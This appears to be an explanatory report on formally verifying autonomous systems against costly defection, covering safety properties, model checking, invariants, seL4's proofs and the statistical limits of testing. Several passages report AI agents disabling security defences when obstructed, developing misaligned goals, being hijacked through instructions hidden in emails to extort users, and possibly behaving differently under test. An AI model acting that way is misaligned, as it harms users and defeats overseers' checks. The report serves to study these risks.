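# Formal verification of autonomous systems that could defect at high cost

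## What formal verification is, and what defection by an autonomous system means

Formal verification is the practice of proving mathematically that a model of a system meets a specification in every run the model allows. A specification is a precise written statement of what the system must or must not do. Because the result is available before the system acts, the method is attractive for autonomous systems, which decide for themselves what to do and when. Examples include driverless cars, unmanned aircraft, and software agents that read their owner's email and pay the bills. People and other machines plan around what such a system will do, and sometimes a single departure from the expected behavior would ruin those relying on it.

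### Systems, runs and specifications

The state of a program that pays a company's invoices might consist of the balance, the invoices waiting and the approvals on file. Each action produces a new state, and a run is the whole sequence of states from the start. Alpern and Schneider's *Defining Liveness* (1985) models runs as infinite sequences (a run that stops repeats its last state forever) and defines a property as a set of such sequences. A program has the property if every sequence it can produce is in the set.

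The system here is the payment program. Its environment is everything outside it that can affect it, including the bank, the suppliers, other companies' agents, and anyone who can send it an email. The program's specification might be that no payment leaves the account without the finance officer's approval. A proof that the program meets this specification would need assumptions, which are statements about the environment, agents or machine that the proof takes as given. One assumption is presumably that only the finance officer can write to the approvals file.

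The payment rule is a safety property, a requirement that some bad event never happens. Write $S^{\omega}$ for the set of all infinite sequences of states and $\sigma_i$ for the first $i$ states of a run $\sigma$. Then $P$ is a safety property if, for every run $\sigma$,

$$\sigma \notin P \;\Rightarrow\; \exists i \ge 0 \;\; \forall \beta \in S^{\omega}: \; \sigma_i\beta \notin P$$

This means that a run that breaks the rule does so at some identifiable point, and no continuation $\beta$ can turn it back into a run that kept the rule. A refund, for example, does not undo the unapproved payment. Alpern and Schneider call the bad event "irremediable" regardless of the size of the damage, so the term applies equally to an unapproved payment of one cent and one that empties the account.

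Safety properties can never require anything to happen, so a payment program that never pays anyone satisfies the rule. The requirement that every approved invoice eventually gets paid is a liveness property, which requires some good event to happen. Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. A ban on ruinous acts is a safety property. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) applies this idea to agents with a "safety envelope", a set of permitted states $S_{\text{safe}}$. An agent satisfies the envelope if every state it could reach, under any policy (rule for picking actions) it might generate, lies inside. The hard part is covering every such policy, since nobody knows the agent's policy in advance.

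Testing means running the system on chosen inputs and observing its behavior. Testing it on ten thousand invoices shows how it handles those invoices and supports only statistical inferences about others. Formal verification uses logical proof to establish properties of a model of the system, so it also covers runs that nobody has tried. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026), a thesis on getting language models to construct such proofs, describes the advantage over testing as a guarantee that the implementation adheres to its full specification, and notes that verification remains rare in production systems.

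Engineers use "verification" on its own more broadly. NASA defines product verification as establishing that an end product conforms to its requirements, which can involve tests as well as proofs. *Requirements Engineering for Software and Systems* credits Barry Boehm in 1984 with the usual mnemonic for distinguishing verification from validation. The question for verification is "am I building the product right?", and for validation it is "am I building the right product?"

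A system can meet its specification and still not do what people want. Suppose a robot vacuum cleaner is specified to clean up as much dirt as possible and can empty its own container. It can comply fully by dumping the dirt on the floor and cleaning it up again, indefinitely. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2015) use this example in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*. They add that verifying the specification as well cannot fix the problem, because "beneficial" and "desirable" have no separate formal definition to check it against.

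### What counts as defection

The term "defection" comes from game theory, in particular the Prisoner's Dilemma. Two agents, A and B, have an agreement. Each chooses once whether to keep it (cooperate) or break it (defect), without knowing what the other will do. Each pair of payoffs below lists A's first and B's second.

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
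| A defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B cooperates, A gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If B defects, A gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. So A does better by defecting whatever B does, and the same is true for B. They end up with 1 each when they could have had 3 each. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) gives the general condition as $T > R > P > S$, where $T$ is the temptation to defect alone, $R$ is the reward for mutual cooperation, $P$ is the punishment for mutual defection, and $S$ is the payoff of the "sucker" who cooperates alone. Any numbers in this order create the same dilemma. When the same players meet repeatedly, they can punish each other for earlier moves, which makes cooperation easier to sustain. The one-shot version fits ruinous defections better, because the victim may not survive to play again.

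In this report, an agent defects whenever it departs from the behaviour others rely on because of its incentives, goals it has learned, or takeover by an attacker. The game-theoretic sense of "defection" is too narrow for autonomous systems.

The case in the table is defection caused by incentives. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, expect that high-stakes situations may put agents under extreme pressure to defect, even with good assurances about their everyday performance. They also describe a 2024 benchmark in which language models had to share a fishing lake, a pasture and a limit on pollution. Even the best models at the time exhausted the resource in nearly half of the cases. When one agent started taking too much, the others often took more too.

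An autonomous system can defect because of goals it has learned, even without a payoff table that rewards defection. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore et al., 2026) warns that the models inside agents could develop misaligned objectives and work against their developers and users. It also cites research in which agents on harmless tasks exploited vulnerabilities and disabled security defences when they ran into obstacles, without any malicious instruction. It's not obvious whether to attribute this behaviour to goals or incentives, and the distinction makes little difference to someone relying on the agent.

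An attacker can take over an agent even if nothing is wrong with the agent's goals. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, a post from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), describes how an attacker hides instructions in an email, file or website that the agent will read as it works. The agent then carries out the attacker's task instead of the user's.

An ordinary fault can do as much harm as defection. In 2003 an automated American missile defence system shot down a British aircraft and killed both people on board. Hammond and colleagues recount that its operators had one minute to override the system but trusted it. The same report describes an experiment with two driving models, one trained to yield to ambulances by moving to the right, as in the United States, and the other by moving to the left, as in India. Although neither had anything to gain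 from blocking the ambulance, together they failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations.

Unlike a fault, defection can be timed. A worn sensor is no more likely to fail when failure would do the most harm, but an agent with a reason to defect, or an attacker steering it, can wait for such a moment or search for an input that brings one about. CAISI measured a similar effect on a model from October 2024, now long out of date. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time, while the strongest attack designed for that model succeeded 81% of the time. The failure rate in ordinary use is therefore a poor guide to how often an agent will fail when the agent or an attacker chooses the circumstances.

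### Who bears the cost

"Defection at high cost" can mean that the defection causes a large loss to others or that the defector itself takes a large loss. In the table, when A defects against a cooperating B, only B loses, dropping from 3 to 0, while A gains 2.

If the lone cooperator's payoff falls from 0 to −1,000, A's defection costs B 1,003 and still gains A 2. B's larger loss gives A no reason to cooperate. The change makes things worse, because A could also be the one betrayed. If A suspects that B will defect, A must choose between 1 for defecting and −1,000 for cooperating, so fear alone is a sufficient reason to defect first.

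A fine for defecting of a little over 2 would make cooperation A's best choice if B cooperates, but the fine would have to exceed 1,001 to make cooperation A's best choice whatever B does. Good assurance that B cannot defect would remove most of that difference, so the small fine would be enough. The harm defection does to others therefore determines how much assurance is worth, but only a loss to the defector deters defection.

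Hammond and colleagues observe that when two autonomous vehicles share a road, a collision would hurt both parties far more than either could gain from a risky overtaking manoeuvre. Each therefore has a strong incentive to keep to its lane, and the remaining danger comes mostly from error.

In one of the hijacking tasks that CAISI tested, the agent emails the five largest files in the user's cloud drive to a stranger, deletes the originals, and sends the user a ransom demand. Deterrence would have almost no effect here, because the user may lose everything in those files while the software loses nothing and the attacker, probably anonymous and far away, risks little. Deterrence is also difficult without hijacking, since an operator can deploy an agent remotely, delete it and create another. This is one reason Hammond and colleagues expect such agents to receive little trust by default.

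They define an actor as committed when going back on its word would be either costly to itself or impossible. Formal verification belongs to the second case, where a proof might show that a system cannot defect. Fines, reputations and threats work through cost, and they can also be dangerous. The Soviet Union built a system known as Dead Hand to guarantee nuclear retaliation even if its leaders were incapacitated, and once triggered it would have left little chance to override it.

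### The argument for proof before operation

The case for using formal verification against defection has three steps:

1. Some defections cannot be learned from afterwards.
2. Assurance against them must therefore come before the system operates.
3. A proof gives that assurance, on stated assumptions.

People can learn from many expensive failures. On 6 May 2010 the US stock market lost about a trillion dollars in fifteen minutes, with high-frequency trading algorithms contributing. A temporary halt interrupted trading, and researchers have studied the episode since. The argument concerns losses that don't allow this kind of learning, because they are permanent or leave nobody able to correct the system. The formal definition of a safety property doesn't distinguish these losses from others, as the one-cent payment showed, so people have to decide which states belong on the list. Even when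 a loss is final for its victim, others may learn from it. The premise is strongest where the first occurrence would harm everyone who might have learned from it, and it weakens as the damage gets more local.

Monitoring an agent and blocking bad actions as they happen still requires assurance before operation, because the monitor has to work the first time and somebody needs grounds for believing that it will. If the monitors are people, Gekker and colleagues think it will likely be infeasible for them to observe more than a small part of what numerous, fast agents do. A more serious gap in the argument for formal verification is that assurance before operation need not come from proof. Testing also happens before operation, and so does a decision not to deploy. The argument therefore also needs the claim that tests leave too much open when an agent can choose when to defect.

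Russell and colleagues write the general form of a verification theorem as: if the environment satisfies assumptions $\phi$, then behaviour satisfies requirements $\psi$. In the payment example, $\phi$ includes the claim that only the finance officer can write to the approvals file. If a thief gets the officer's password and steals the money, that assumption has failed, but the theorem remains true. The company also loses the money if the officer approves a forged invoice, even though the assumption about the file still holds. The fault is then in $\psi$, which required approval when the company wanted genuine invoices. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, recommends that developers present a verified agent as having a partial guarantee, conditional on how complete the specification is, because a certificate creates an expectation of safety that the specification may not support.

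By 2013, computer scientists who programmed decision-making agents for satellites, rescue robots and unmanned aircraft had made versions of the argument. They noted that a safety case for an aircraft ordinarily assumes that the pilot will try to keep it safe. Nobody has to assume this of a program, because its possible choices can be checked exhaustively. They claimed only that such a check could show that the agent never chooses something it believes to be unsafe, though its beliefs might still be false.

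Russell and colleagues brought the subject to a much larger audience. Their document drew on a 2015 conference and became the basis of an open letter with more than 8,000 signatures. They cited seL4, an operating-system kernel (the core program that controls the rest of a machine) that had already passed a mathematical check against a formal specification. They wanted to build AI systems on verified software like this and to verify the systems' own designs, but conceded that much remained to be done for agents that learn.

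More recent proposals rely less on the agent itself. *Containment Verification* (2026) objects that existing safety methods for AI agents all depend on properties of the AI, such as successful training, whereas engineers in dangerous industries have historically relied on fail-safes that hold even when the controlled system misbehaves. It proposes verifying the software between the model and the outside world. Most of the projects that Gekker and colleagues suggest in their field-wide agenda for AI security also concern infrastructure, such as networks with a provable limit on how much data an agent can upload, or logs guaranteed to be complete.

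That agenda ranks formal verification of security properties ninth among its ten most important priorities. The ranking comes from a workshop of 14 participants, so the difference between ninth and seventh probably means little. The agenda also discloses conflicts of interest, including that one of its authors co-founded a company that sells oversight tools for AI agents and could benefit from this recommendation. RAND, the research organisation where several of the authors work, gave independent reviewers that disclosure and had them look for bias. At best, the ranking shows that a group of informed people think the work matters, which isn't enough to show that it succeeds.

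Formal verification is not among the agenda's ten most cost-effective priorities. Cost-effectiveness here weighs an area's importance against the effort it requires and the attention it already gets. The agenda acknowledges that verified software has historically been extremely labour-intensive to produce, but expresses hope that AI coding agents will reduce that labour.

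## How a proof covers every run without running the system

A proof can cover infinitely many runs in two main ways. Sometimes every run stays within a set of states small enough to list, and sometimes one argument applies to every possible step in any run. An example with two vehicles and a narrow bridge illustrates both.

### Searching every state

Vehicles A and B share a one-lane bridge. Each vehicle is away, waiting or crossing. There is also a lock, perhaps a record on a roadside computer, which is free unless one of the vehicles holds it. The rules are:

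- A vehicle that is away may start waiting at any time.
- A waiting vehicle may enter only if the lock is free, and it takes the lock as it enters.
- A crossing vehicle may leave at any time, and it releases the lock as it leaves.

At the start, both vehicles are away and the lock is free. The specification is that the two vehicles never cross at the same time. The model assumes that both vehicles obey the rules, so a proof about the model does not cover a vehicle that ignores the lock.

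A, B and the lock can each be in three situations, which makes 27 combinations. We can find the ones that can occur by starting from the initial combination, following every permitted step, and repeating this from each new combination until no new ones turn up.

| State | A | B | Lock | Possible next states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | away | away | free | 2, 3 |
| 2 | waiting | away | free | 4, 5 |
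| 3 | away | waiting | free | 4, 6 |
| 4 | waiting | waiting | free | 7, 8 |
| 5 | crossing | away | A | 1, 7 |
| 6 | away | crossing | B | 1, 8 |
| 7 | crossing | waiting | A | 3 |
| 8 | waiting | crossing | B | 2 |

The search ends after 14 steps and eight states. Every run, however long, is a path through these eight rows, and no row has both vehicles crossing.

Model checking is the automated form of this search. When a model checker reaches a forbidden state, it also reports the steps that led there. If the vehicles' software checked the lock in one step and took it in the next, the model checker would find a run in which both vehicles wait, A finds the lock free, B also finds it free, and both enter. The original model has no such run because it treats checking and taking the lock as one indivisible step. The result applies to the real lock only if it works the same way.

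The rules keep the vehicles apart, but the table also shows that they don't guarantee liveness, which here means that a waiting vehicle eventually gets across. A run can cycle through states 4, 7 and 3 forever, with A crossing repeatedly while B waits. Preventing this would take a further rule, such as first come, first served.

### Proving an invariant

Deductive proof reasons from the rules instead of listing states. Its main tool is the invariant, a statement that is true at the start and that every step preserves. If the invariant also rules out the bad event, the bad event can never happen. For a state $s$ and any state $s'$ one step later, an invariant $I$ has to satisfy

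$$\text{Start}(s) \Rightarrow I(s), \qquad I(s) \wedge \text{Step}(s,s') \Rightarrow I(s'), \qquad I(s) \Rightarrow \text{Safe}(s)$$

The specification itself, "never both crossing", cannot serve as $I$ because it fails the middle condition. It holds when A is crossing, B is waiting and the lock is free, since only one vehicle is crossing. But B may enter next, which makes it false. The search showed that the system never reaches this state, but the middle condition applies to every state where $I$ holds, reachable or not. "Never both crossing" holds in 24 of the 27 combinations, and from two of those a single step can put both vehicles on the bridge.

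The way out is to prove something stronger: a vehicle is crossing exactly when it holds the lock. This is true at the start, when nobody is crossing and nobody holds the lock. A can then take three kinds of step:

- A starts waiting. It wasn't crossing before and isn't now, and the lock hasn't changed.
- A enters. The lock was free, so B wasn't crossing. Now A is crossing and holds the lock, and B does neither.
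- A leaves. A held the lock, so B didn't, and B wasn't crossing. Now neither vehicle is crossing and the lock is free.

The same reasoning works for B. Since the lock never has two holders, there are never two vehicles crossing.

This invariant holds in exactly the eight reachable states. In general, an invariant can also hold in unreachable states if it satisfies all three conditions. Checking the conditions is routine work that a computer does well, but finding the right invariant usually takes more thought because it has to capture why the design works.

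### When there are too many states

With $n$ vehicles there are $3^n(n+1)$ combinations. If the lock is free, each vehicle is away or waiting, which gives $2^n$ reachable states. If one of the $n$ vehicles holds it, the others are away or waiting, which gives another $n2^{n-1}$. The total is $2^{n-1}(n+2)$ reachable states.

| Vehicles | Combinations | Reachable states |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 27 | 8 |
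| 10 | 649,539 | 6,144 |
| 20 | about 73 billion | about 11.5 million |
| 50 | about $3.7 \times 10^{25}$ | about $2.9 \times 10^{16}$ |

A search that checks a billion states a second would take about eleven months for 50 vehicles and about two quadrillion years for 100. This growth is called state explosion. The problem is worse for ordinary software, where a single kilobyte of memory has $2^{8192}$ possible contents, or roughly $10^{2466}$.

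The invariant proof barely changes with the number of vehicles. A vehicle enters only when the lock is free, which means no other vehicle is crossing, whether there is one other or ninety-nine.

A search can also use a coarser model. The vehicles are interchangeable, so the model only has to record how many are waiting and whether one is crossing. For 100 vehicles, that leaves 201 states.

Another way to simplify is over-approximation, which uses a model that allows everything the real system can do and possibly more. The bridge model already does this by letting a vehicle leave at any moment after entering, although a real one needs some seconds to cross. If no run of the more permissive model breaks the specification, no real run does either. This reasoning is sound only if the model includes every real run. A model in which the two vehicles never wait at the same time would also be simpler,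 but it would omit real runs, and one of them could contain a fault.

Over-approximation can produce false alarms. If the bridge model leaves out the lock and lets a waiting vehicle enter at any time, all nine combinations of A and B become reachable, including the one where both are crossing. This alarm doesn't show whether both vehicles can cross at once on the real bridge. Someone then has to add detail back to the model until the proof succeeds or the fault turns out to be real.

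### From the model to the code

The bridge model is still not software. Refinement closes that gap by proving that a detailed description of a system does only what a simpler description allows. The proof uses a relation $R$ that matches each state $s$ of the detailed system with states $\sigma$ of the simple one. The starting states must match, and every detailed step must have a counterpart:

$$R(\sigma,s) \wedge (s \to s') \;\Rightarrow\; \exists \sigma' : (\sigma \to \sigma') \wedge R(\sigma',s')$$

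Suppose the real bridge computer keeps waiting vehicles in a queue and admits the one at the front. In the model, any waiting vehicle can enter when the lock is free, including the one at the front of the queue. Every run of the queue software is therefore also a run of the model, so the proof of "never both crossing" covers the software too.

Secrecy doesn't carry over from the model to the software as easily. The model leaves open which vehicle to admit, so software that always admits the one carrying more cash follows the model perfectly. But anyone watching the bridge can then tell which vehicle has more cash to steal.

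### What no verifier can do

No verifier can correctly decide, for every program, whether it is safe. The reason goes back to the halting problem, which is to decide whether a given program ever stops. Suppose a program H always answered this correctly. Then someone could write a program F that runs H on F itself and does the opposite, looping forever if H outputs "stops" and stopping if H outputs "loops". H is wrong about F either way, so H cannot exist.

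The same problem applies to safety properties. *Why Writing Correct Software Is Hard* states that no program can decide, for every program, whether that program ever reaches a given state. In the bridge example, take any program P and build a controller that keeps the bridge closed while P runs and lets both vehicles on if P finishes. This controller is safe exactly when P never stops, so a verifier that was right about every controller would solve the halting problem. Rice's theorem extends this conclusion to every property of what programs compute, except those that all programs have or all lack.

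These results rule out a verifier that takes any program as input, always finishes and always gives the correct yes or no. Real computers have finite memory, so an exhaustive search would finish in principle, but a single kilobyte has about $10^{2466}$ possible states, too many to search in practice.

A verifier that may answer "unknown" can always finish and still be sound, but it will reject some harmless programs. That may be a good trade for the payment program in the previous section, since rejecting a harmless version causes some inconvenience, while approving a harmful one could empty the account.

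The other way around undecidability is to choose the program. An engineer has to verify only one system and can rewrite the parts that are hard to prove correct. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026), which covers the verification of a small operating-system kernel with the help of AI agents, notes that developers designed or redesigned most earlier verified kernels for verification. So undecidability doesn't rule out a proof about an autonomous agent, but nobody can count on an automatic procedure to decide whether a property holds for an agent built without proof in mind, or for code that agent writes later.

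### seL4

The seL4 kernel is a good test of how far these methods reach. A kernel has unrestricted access to the machine, so one fault in it can undo every protection built on top. seL4 is a microkernel, so it provides only basic functions such as separating programs from each other, passing messages between them and sharing out processor time. File systems, networking and device drivers run as ordinary programs outside it. A program can use an object, such as a block of memory, only if it holds a capability, which is a token that grants that right.

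Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009), in *seL4*, report the original proof. They worked in Isabelle/HOL, a theorem prover in which people construct a proof and the computer checks every step. They related three descriptions of the kernel, and its scheduler, which decides what runs next, shows how these differ:

- In the abstract specification, the scheduler picks any program that is ready to run, or none.
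- In the executable specification, it searches a set of queues in order of priority.
- In the C code, it does this with pointers and arrays.

The team proved that the C code refines the executable specification and that the executable specification refines the abstract one, so the C code does only what the abstract specification allows. They also proved that, if the assumptions hold, the kernel never crashes and every call to it eventually returns. In the model, programs running on the kernel can change anything within their reach in any way, so the result covers buggy and malicious programs too.

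The kernel had about 8,700 lines of C and 600 of assembly code. The research group Trustworthy Systems puts the verified part at 7,500 lines of C and the proof at 200,000 lines. By 2014 the proofs and specifications had grown to 480,000 lines, and Heiser (2026), in *seL4*, puts them at well over a million. Klein, Andronick and colleagues (2014), in *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, give the effort behind each part, some of it from rough estimates:

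| Work | Effort |
|---|---|
| Designing and writing the kernel | 2.2 person-years |
| General proof tools and libraries | 9 person-years |
| Correctness proof specific to seL4 | 11 person-years |
| Integrity proof | 7.4 person-months |
| Confidentiality proof, with changes to the kernel and specification | 40.7 person-months |
| Proof about the compiled machine code | 2 person-years |

Most of the work went into invariants. The team proved more than 150 of them, which took 80% of the effort in the step between the two specifications. Some resemble the bridge invariant, such as the one stating that if a capability to reply to a program exists, that program must be waiting for a reply. Both link a token in one place, the lock or the capability, to the condition of something elsewhere. Every kernel operation has to preserve this invariant, even operations that have nothing to do with replies,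 so a small new feature can require a lot of proof work. When the team added reply capabilities, they changed less than 5% of the code but spent about a person-year repairing the proofs.

Verification also found 144 defects in the C code, in addition to the 16 already found by student projects and an early effort to move the kernel to another type of processor. These numbers aren't a fair comparison with testing, since nobody had tested the code systematically. But many of the 144 were simple mistakes such as typing errors, and their effects were often bad enough to crash the kernel or open a security hole.

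The developers designed the kernel from the start to be easier to verify. They avoided some features of the C language, kept interrupts off most of the time the kernel was running, and ran it on a single processor core. Heiser reports that the verification still applies only to single-core configurations and that work on multicore is in progress.

#### The security proofs

Correctness means that the code follows the specification. It doesn't establish that a kernel with this specification keeps programs apart, so the team proved that separately. Integrity means that a program can't change anything without authorisation. To prove it, the team used over-approximation: for each right that a program holds, they defined the most that the right could ever allow it to change. If a block of memory falls outside those limits, the real kernel leaves it untouched, whatever the program does. The work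 took months instead of years because the team could reason about the abstract specification and rely on refinement to extend the result to the code.

Confidentiality was harder to prove because a single run can't show whether it holds. The proof compares two states that look the same to one program but may differ in parts of the system whose information shouldn't reach it. After one step from each, the resulting states must still look the same to that program. The original scheduler failed this requirement because its choices could depend on what other programs were doing, so the team replaced it with one that follows a fixed rota. They also had to remove every choice that the specification left open and that a program could observe, because code can use a secret to make such a choice, as in the example of the cash-carrying vehicle.

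The 2009 proof went only as far as the C code and assumed that the compiler, which turns C into machine code, was correct. A later tool compares the machine code with the C code, function by function, so on supported processors the proof no longer depends on the compiler being correct. Coverage varies between processors, and the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 News* announced the confidentiality proof for 64-bit Arm chips only in 2026.

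#### What the proofs take for granted

The seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume* gives a list of the assumptions. The main ones are that:

- the assembly code, about 340 lines on Arm processors, is correct;
- the start-up code, about 1,200 lines, brings the kernel into a proper initial state;
- the hardware works as the model predicts, and the kernel manages its caches correctly;
- devices that can write directly to memory are absent or don't misbehave;
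- for confidentiality, the model includes every channel through which information could flow.

The foundation acknowledges that the last of these is false, because the proof doesn't cover timing. A program may be able to infer a secret from how long something takes, and Klein and colleagues explained in 2014 that none of their formal models include time. Sison (2026) describes work on extending the proofs to cover timing.

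Much of what people expect from an operating system is outside the proof. *A Survey of Security Research for Operating Systems* (2026) notes that complex parts such as memory management lie outside the kernel. The kernel does contain a verified mechanism for handing out memory, but separate software controls which programs get it. If that software mistakenly gives two programs access to the same block, the kernel will let both use it.

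According to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs*, nobody has found a functional-correctness defect in the verified code since the proof was finished in 2009. People have found defects in every class of unverified code, including the start-up code and the parts that rest on hardware assumptions. The foundation benefits if people believe this record, but the code and proofs are public and the kernel runs in aircraft and mass-produced electric cars, so others have had many chances to disprove it.

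A proof's guarantee holds only if its assumptions do. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* (2026) fixed a flaw that let a program with certain capabilities crash the kernel, even in verified configurations for 32-bit Arm. The kernel could perform cache maintenance on memory that was no longer in use. Because the proof assumed that cache maintenance was correct, the theorem that the kernel never crashes was still true under its assumptions but did not rule out this crash.

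### Attacks that nobody listed

The seL4 Foundation's *What the Proof Implies* claims that the seL4 proof excludes several hacking techniques, even though the specification contains no list of them. One is the buffer overflow, in which an attacker sends more data than the program reserved space for, and the excess overwrites neighbouring memory. If the program later treats that memory as instructions, the attacker has inserted their own code.

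Adam Chlipala, a computer scientist at MIT, turns this into a general argument in *Subversion-Resistance for Free from Formal Verification* (2026). Defenders normally have to anticipate every method of attack, including methods that nobody has invented yet. He argues that a proof of correct behaviour spares them this, and the reasoning is by contradiction:

1. The specification forbids at least one behaviour that a program could produce. Call it BAD.
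2. Suppose that some input lets an attacker run any code they like inside the system.
3. The attacker could then upload a program that does BAD.
4. So the system has a run that violates the specification.
5. The proof covers every input and shows that no such run exists, so there is no such input.

One example is an online service that adds positive numbers. The specification might define the correct sum for every request, or it might require only that each answer is positive. Proving even the weaker version rules out an attacker with full control, because such an attacker could make the service return zero. The argument depends only on what attackers could do, so the defender needn't guess their motives or methods.

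The argument is valid only if "run any code they like" means running code that can affect the behaviour the specification covers. Suppose the adding service passes every answer through a final check that blocks anything below one, and the attackers' code can't bypass the check. The service then satisfies the weak specification even if attackers are running their own programs behind it, using the owner's electricity or returning wrong but positive sums. The stronger specification would rule out the wrong sums, but not the use of electricity.

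Chlipala's shopping agent has the same difficulty, because a loose specification can exclude total control and still allow a good deal of harm. A bug makes the agent repeat its last order over and over, and he suggests that this would violate even the specification "don't exceed the credit-card limit", since the repeated order could be enormous. But an agent with the same bug and a reliable check on the limit could satisfy that specification while spending the rest of the owner's credit. Requiring the user's approval for each order would prevent this.

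Step 5 also requires a model in which the attack could happen. If the model treats memory as separate boxes that can never spill into each other, a proof about the model can't rule out an overflow on a machine where data can spill over. The seL4 team modelled memory as numbered bytes, and their tools required a proof that every use of a pointer was safe. The specification writers therefore didn't have to think about overflows, but someone had to describe the C language accurately enough for an overflow to show up as an error. That description can be reused for many programs.

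Chlipala himself makes two exceptions, one of which is leaks through timing. A specification of the adding service's answers can hold in every run while the delay before each answer reveals a secret. The attacker has injected nothing and every output is correct, so there is no contradiction to derive. Someone has to notice that timing matters and add it to the specification.

The other exception is a system that depends on learned components, the parts whose behaviour comes from training, to meet its specification. Chlipala says much current work in deep learning assumes this dependence. There is then no proof, because nobody can show in advance that the learned part won't do something surprising. The argument does cover a learned part that is only an internal detail of a system whose overall behaviour has a proof, even if an attacker corrupts the training data. For example, if an image recogniser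 only suggests which invoice to look at next, and verified software still requires the finance officer's approval for each payment, then corrupting the recogniser can't produce an unapproved payment.

An agent that follows instructions hidden in an email falls under this exception. The attacker doesn't need to insert any machine code, because the agent is built to act on text. A proof about the surrounding software can still limit what the hijacked agent can do, but the attacker can use it however they like within those limits.

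## What testing can and cannot show, and what a proof costs beside it

Testing doesn't require an invariant, a model or a theorem prover. Suppose someone runs the payment program on ten thousand invoices, compares every payment with the approvals file, and finds an approval for each one. This is evidence about the real program, and we can work out how strong it is with a short calculation.

### What a clean record shows

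Suppose the program makes an unapproved payment with the same unknown probability $p$ on every invoice, independently of the others. The chance of $n$ clean results in a row is then $(1-p)^n$. The 95% bound is the value of $p$ at which such a record would have only a 5% chance of occurring. Since $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$ when $p$ is small,

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \;\Rightarrow\; p \approx \frac{\ln 20}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

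After ten thousand test invoices with no failures, the bound is 3 in 10,000. The true rate may be far lower, or even zero, but the test can't show that. A company that pays 100,000 invoices a year can rule out an average of more than about 30 unapproved payments a year, but it can't rule out 20. To be this confident that the expected number of failures is below one, testers need about three clean tests for every later use.

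That ratio is practical when failures are only a nuisance. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers software that flies aircraft or controls nuclear reactors, where requirements have historically allowed a failure probability of between one in ten million and one in a billion for missions of one to ten hours. If the limit is one failure per billion hours, the bound requires three billion hours of testing without a failure. That would take one computer more than 300,000 years, or 10,000 computers in parallel 34 years. The paper's own example is stricter, allowing a one-in-a-billion chance of failure over a ten-hour mission. At that rate, one computer would run for an average of 1.14 million years before its first failure. Butler and Finelli add that the expense of such tests rarely allows more than ten copies.

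Developers also fix the bugs they find, so a program should improve during testing. To see how much this helps, Butler and Finelli used an experiment in which one program's failure probability per input fell from 98% after the first bug fix to 0.08% after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would meet the requirement after 23 fixes. But the remaining bugs would rarely cause a failure, so testers would need about 340,000 years to find the last of the 23.

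Testing can take much less time for systems that rarely make decisions. If a system receives one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, Butler and Finelli's average wait drops from over a million years to 16 days. But they warn that slow systems usually do more work per input, and that someone has to determine whether each answer was right. The 16 days contain about 14 million tests. If the system were an agent that decides once a month whether to rebalance a pension fund, and an analyst needed a day to judge each decision, the judging alone would take over 50,000 working years.

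Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, similarly concludes that the levels of reliability anyone can justify scientifically are relatively modest. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, is more hopeful and argues that quantification is possible in at least one meaningful case, though probably not practical in all. The two positions are compatible because the amount of testing needed depends on how strict the reliability requirement is. Showing that a system fails no more than once in a thousand uses takes 3,000 tests without a failure, which many projects can manage.

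### Driverless miles

*Driving to Safety*, a RAND report by Kalra and Paddock (2016), calculated how far driverless cars would have to drive to demonstrate their reliability. Crashes involving human drivers in the United States killed about 1.09 people per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars do no worse, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death (*The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*). That mileage comes from the same bound, solved for $n$. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take twelve and a half years to cover it. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone could not provide enough evidence before the cars went into ordinary use.

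A decade later, one company has driven that far. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. It had earlier reported a pace of over 4 million miles a week. At that pace, the total passed 275 million in early July and would be near 360 million by early December.

The mileage doesn't settle the question that Kalra and Paddock posed. Their calculation requires a record with no deaths, and Waymo reports 0.01 crashes causing serious injury or death per million miles, or about three in all. If one of the three was fatal, the required distance rises from 275 million to about 435 million miles. The total also pools many software releases, each of which Waymo evaluated before putting it on the road, and a fault in the newest release has had far fewer miles in which to appear. The cars were already carrying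 passengers while this evidence accumulated, so the public bore the risk.

The same miles are enough to measure the rate of more common accidents. Waymo's human benchmark for serious crashes is 0.21 per million miles, or about 57 over the same distance. Waymo had three, and chance is a very unlikely explanation for the difference. The numbers come from the company, but they are based on crash reports that federal rules require, and the data are public. Driving experience can therefore show a great deal about injuries and still leave the death rate uncertain, because deaths are much rarer.

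### How a defecting agent breaks the calculation

A program gives a right or wrong answer to each input. As Butler and Finelli explain, the failures look random because the environment supplies the inputs unpredictably. A failure rate therefore describes the program and its environment together. Write $w_s$ for how often situation $s$ comes up in use and $d_s$ for the agent's probability of defecting in it. The rate that matters is

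$$p_{\text{use}} = \sum_s w_s\, d_s$$

Tests estimate this number only if each situation comes up about as often in them as in deployment, and the agent behaves the same way in both, so that $d_s$ doesn't change.

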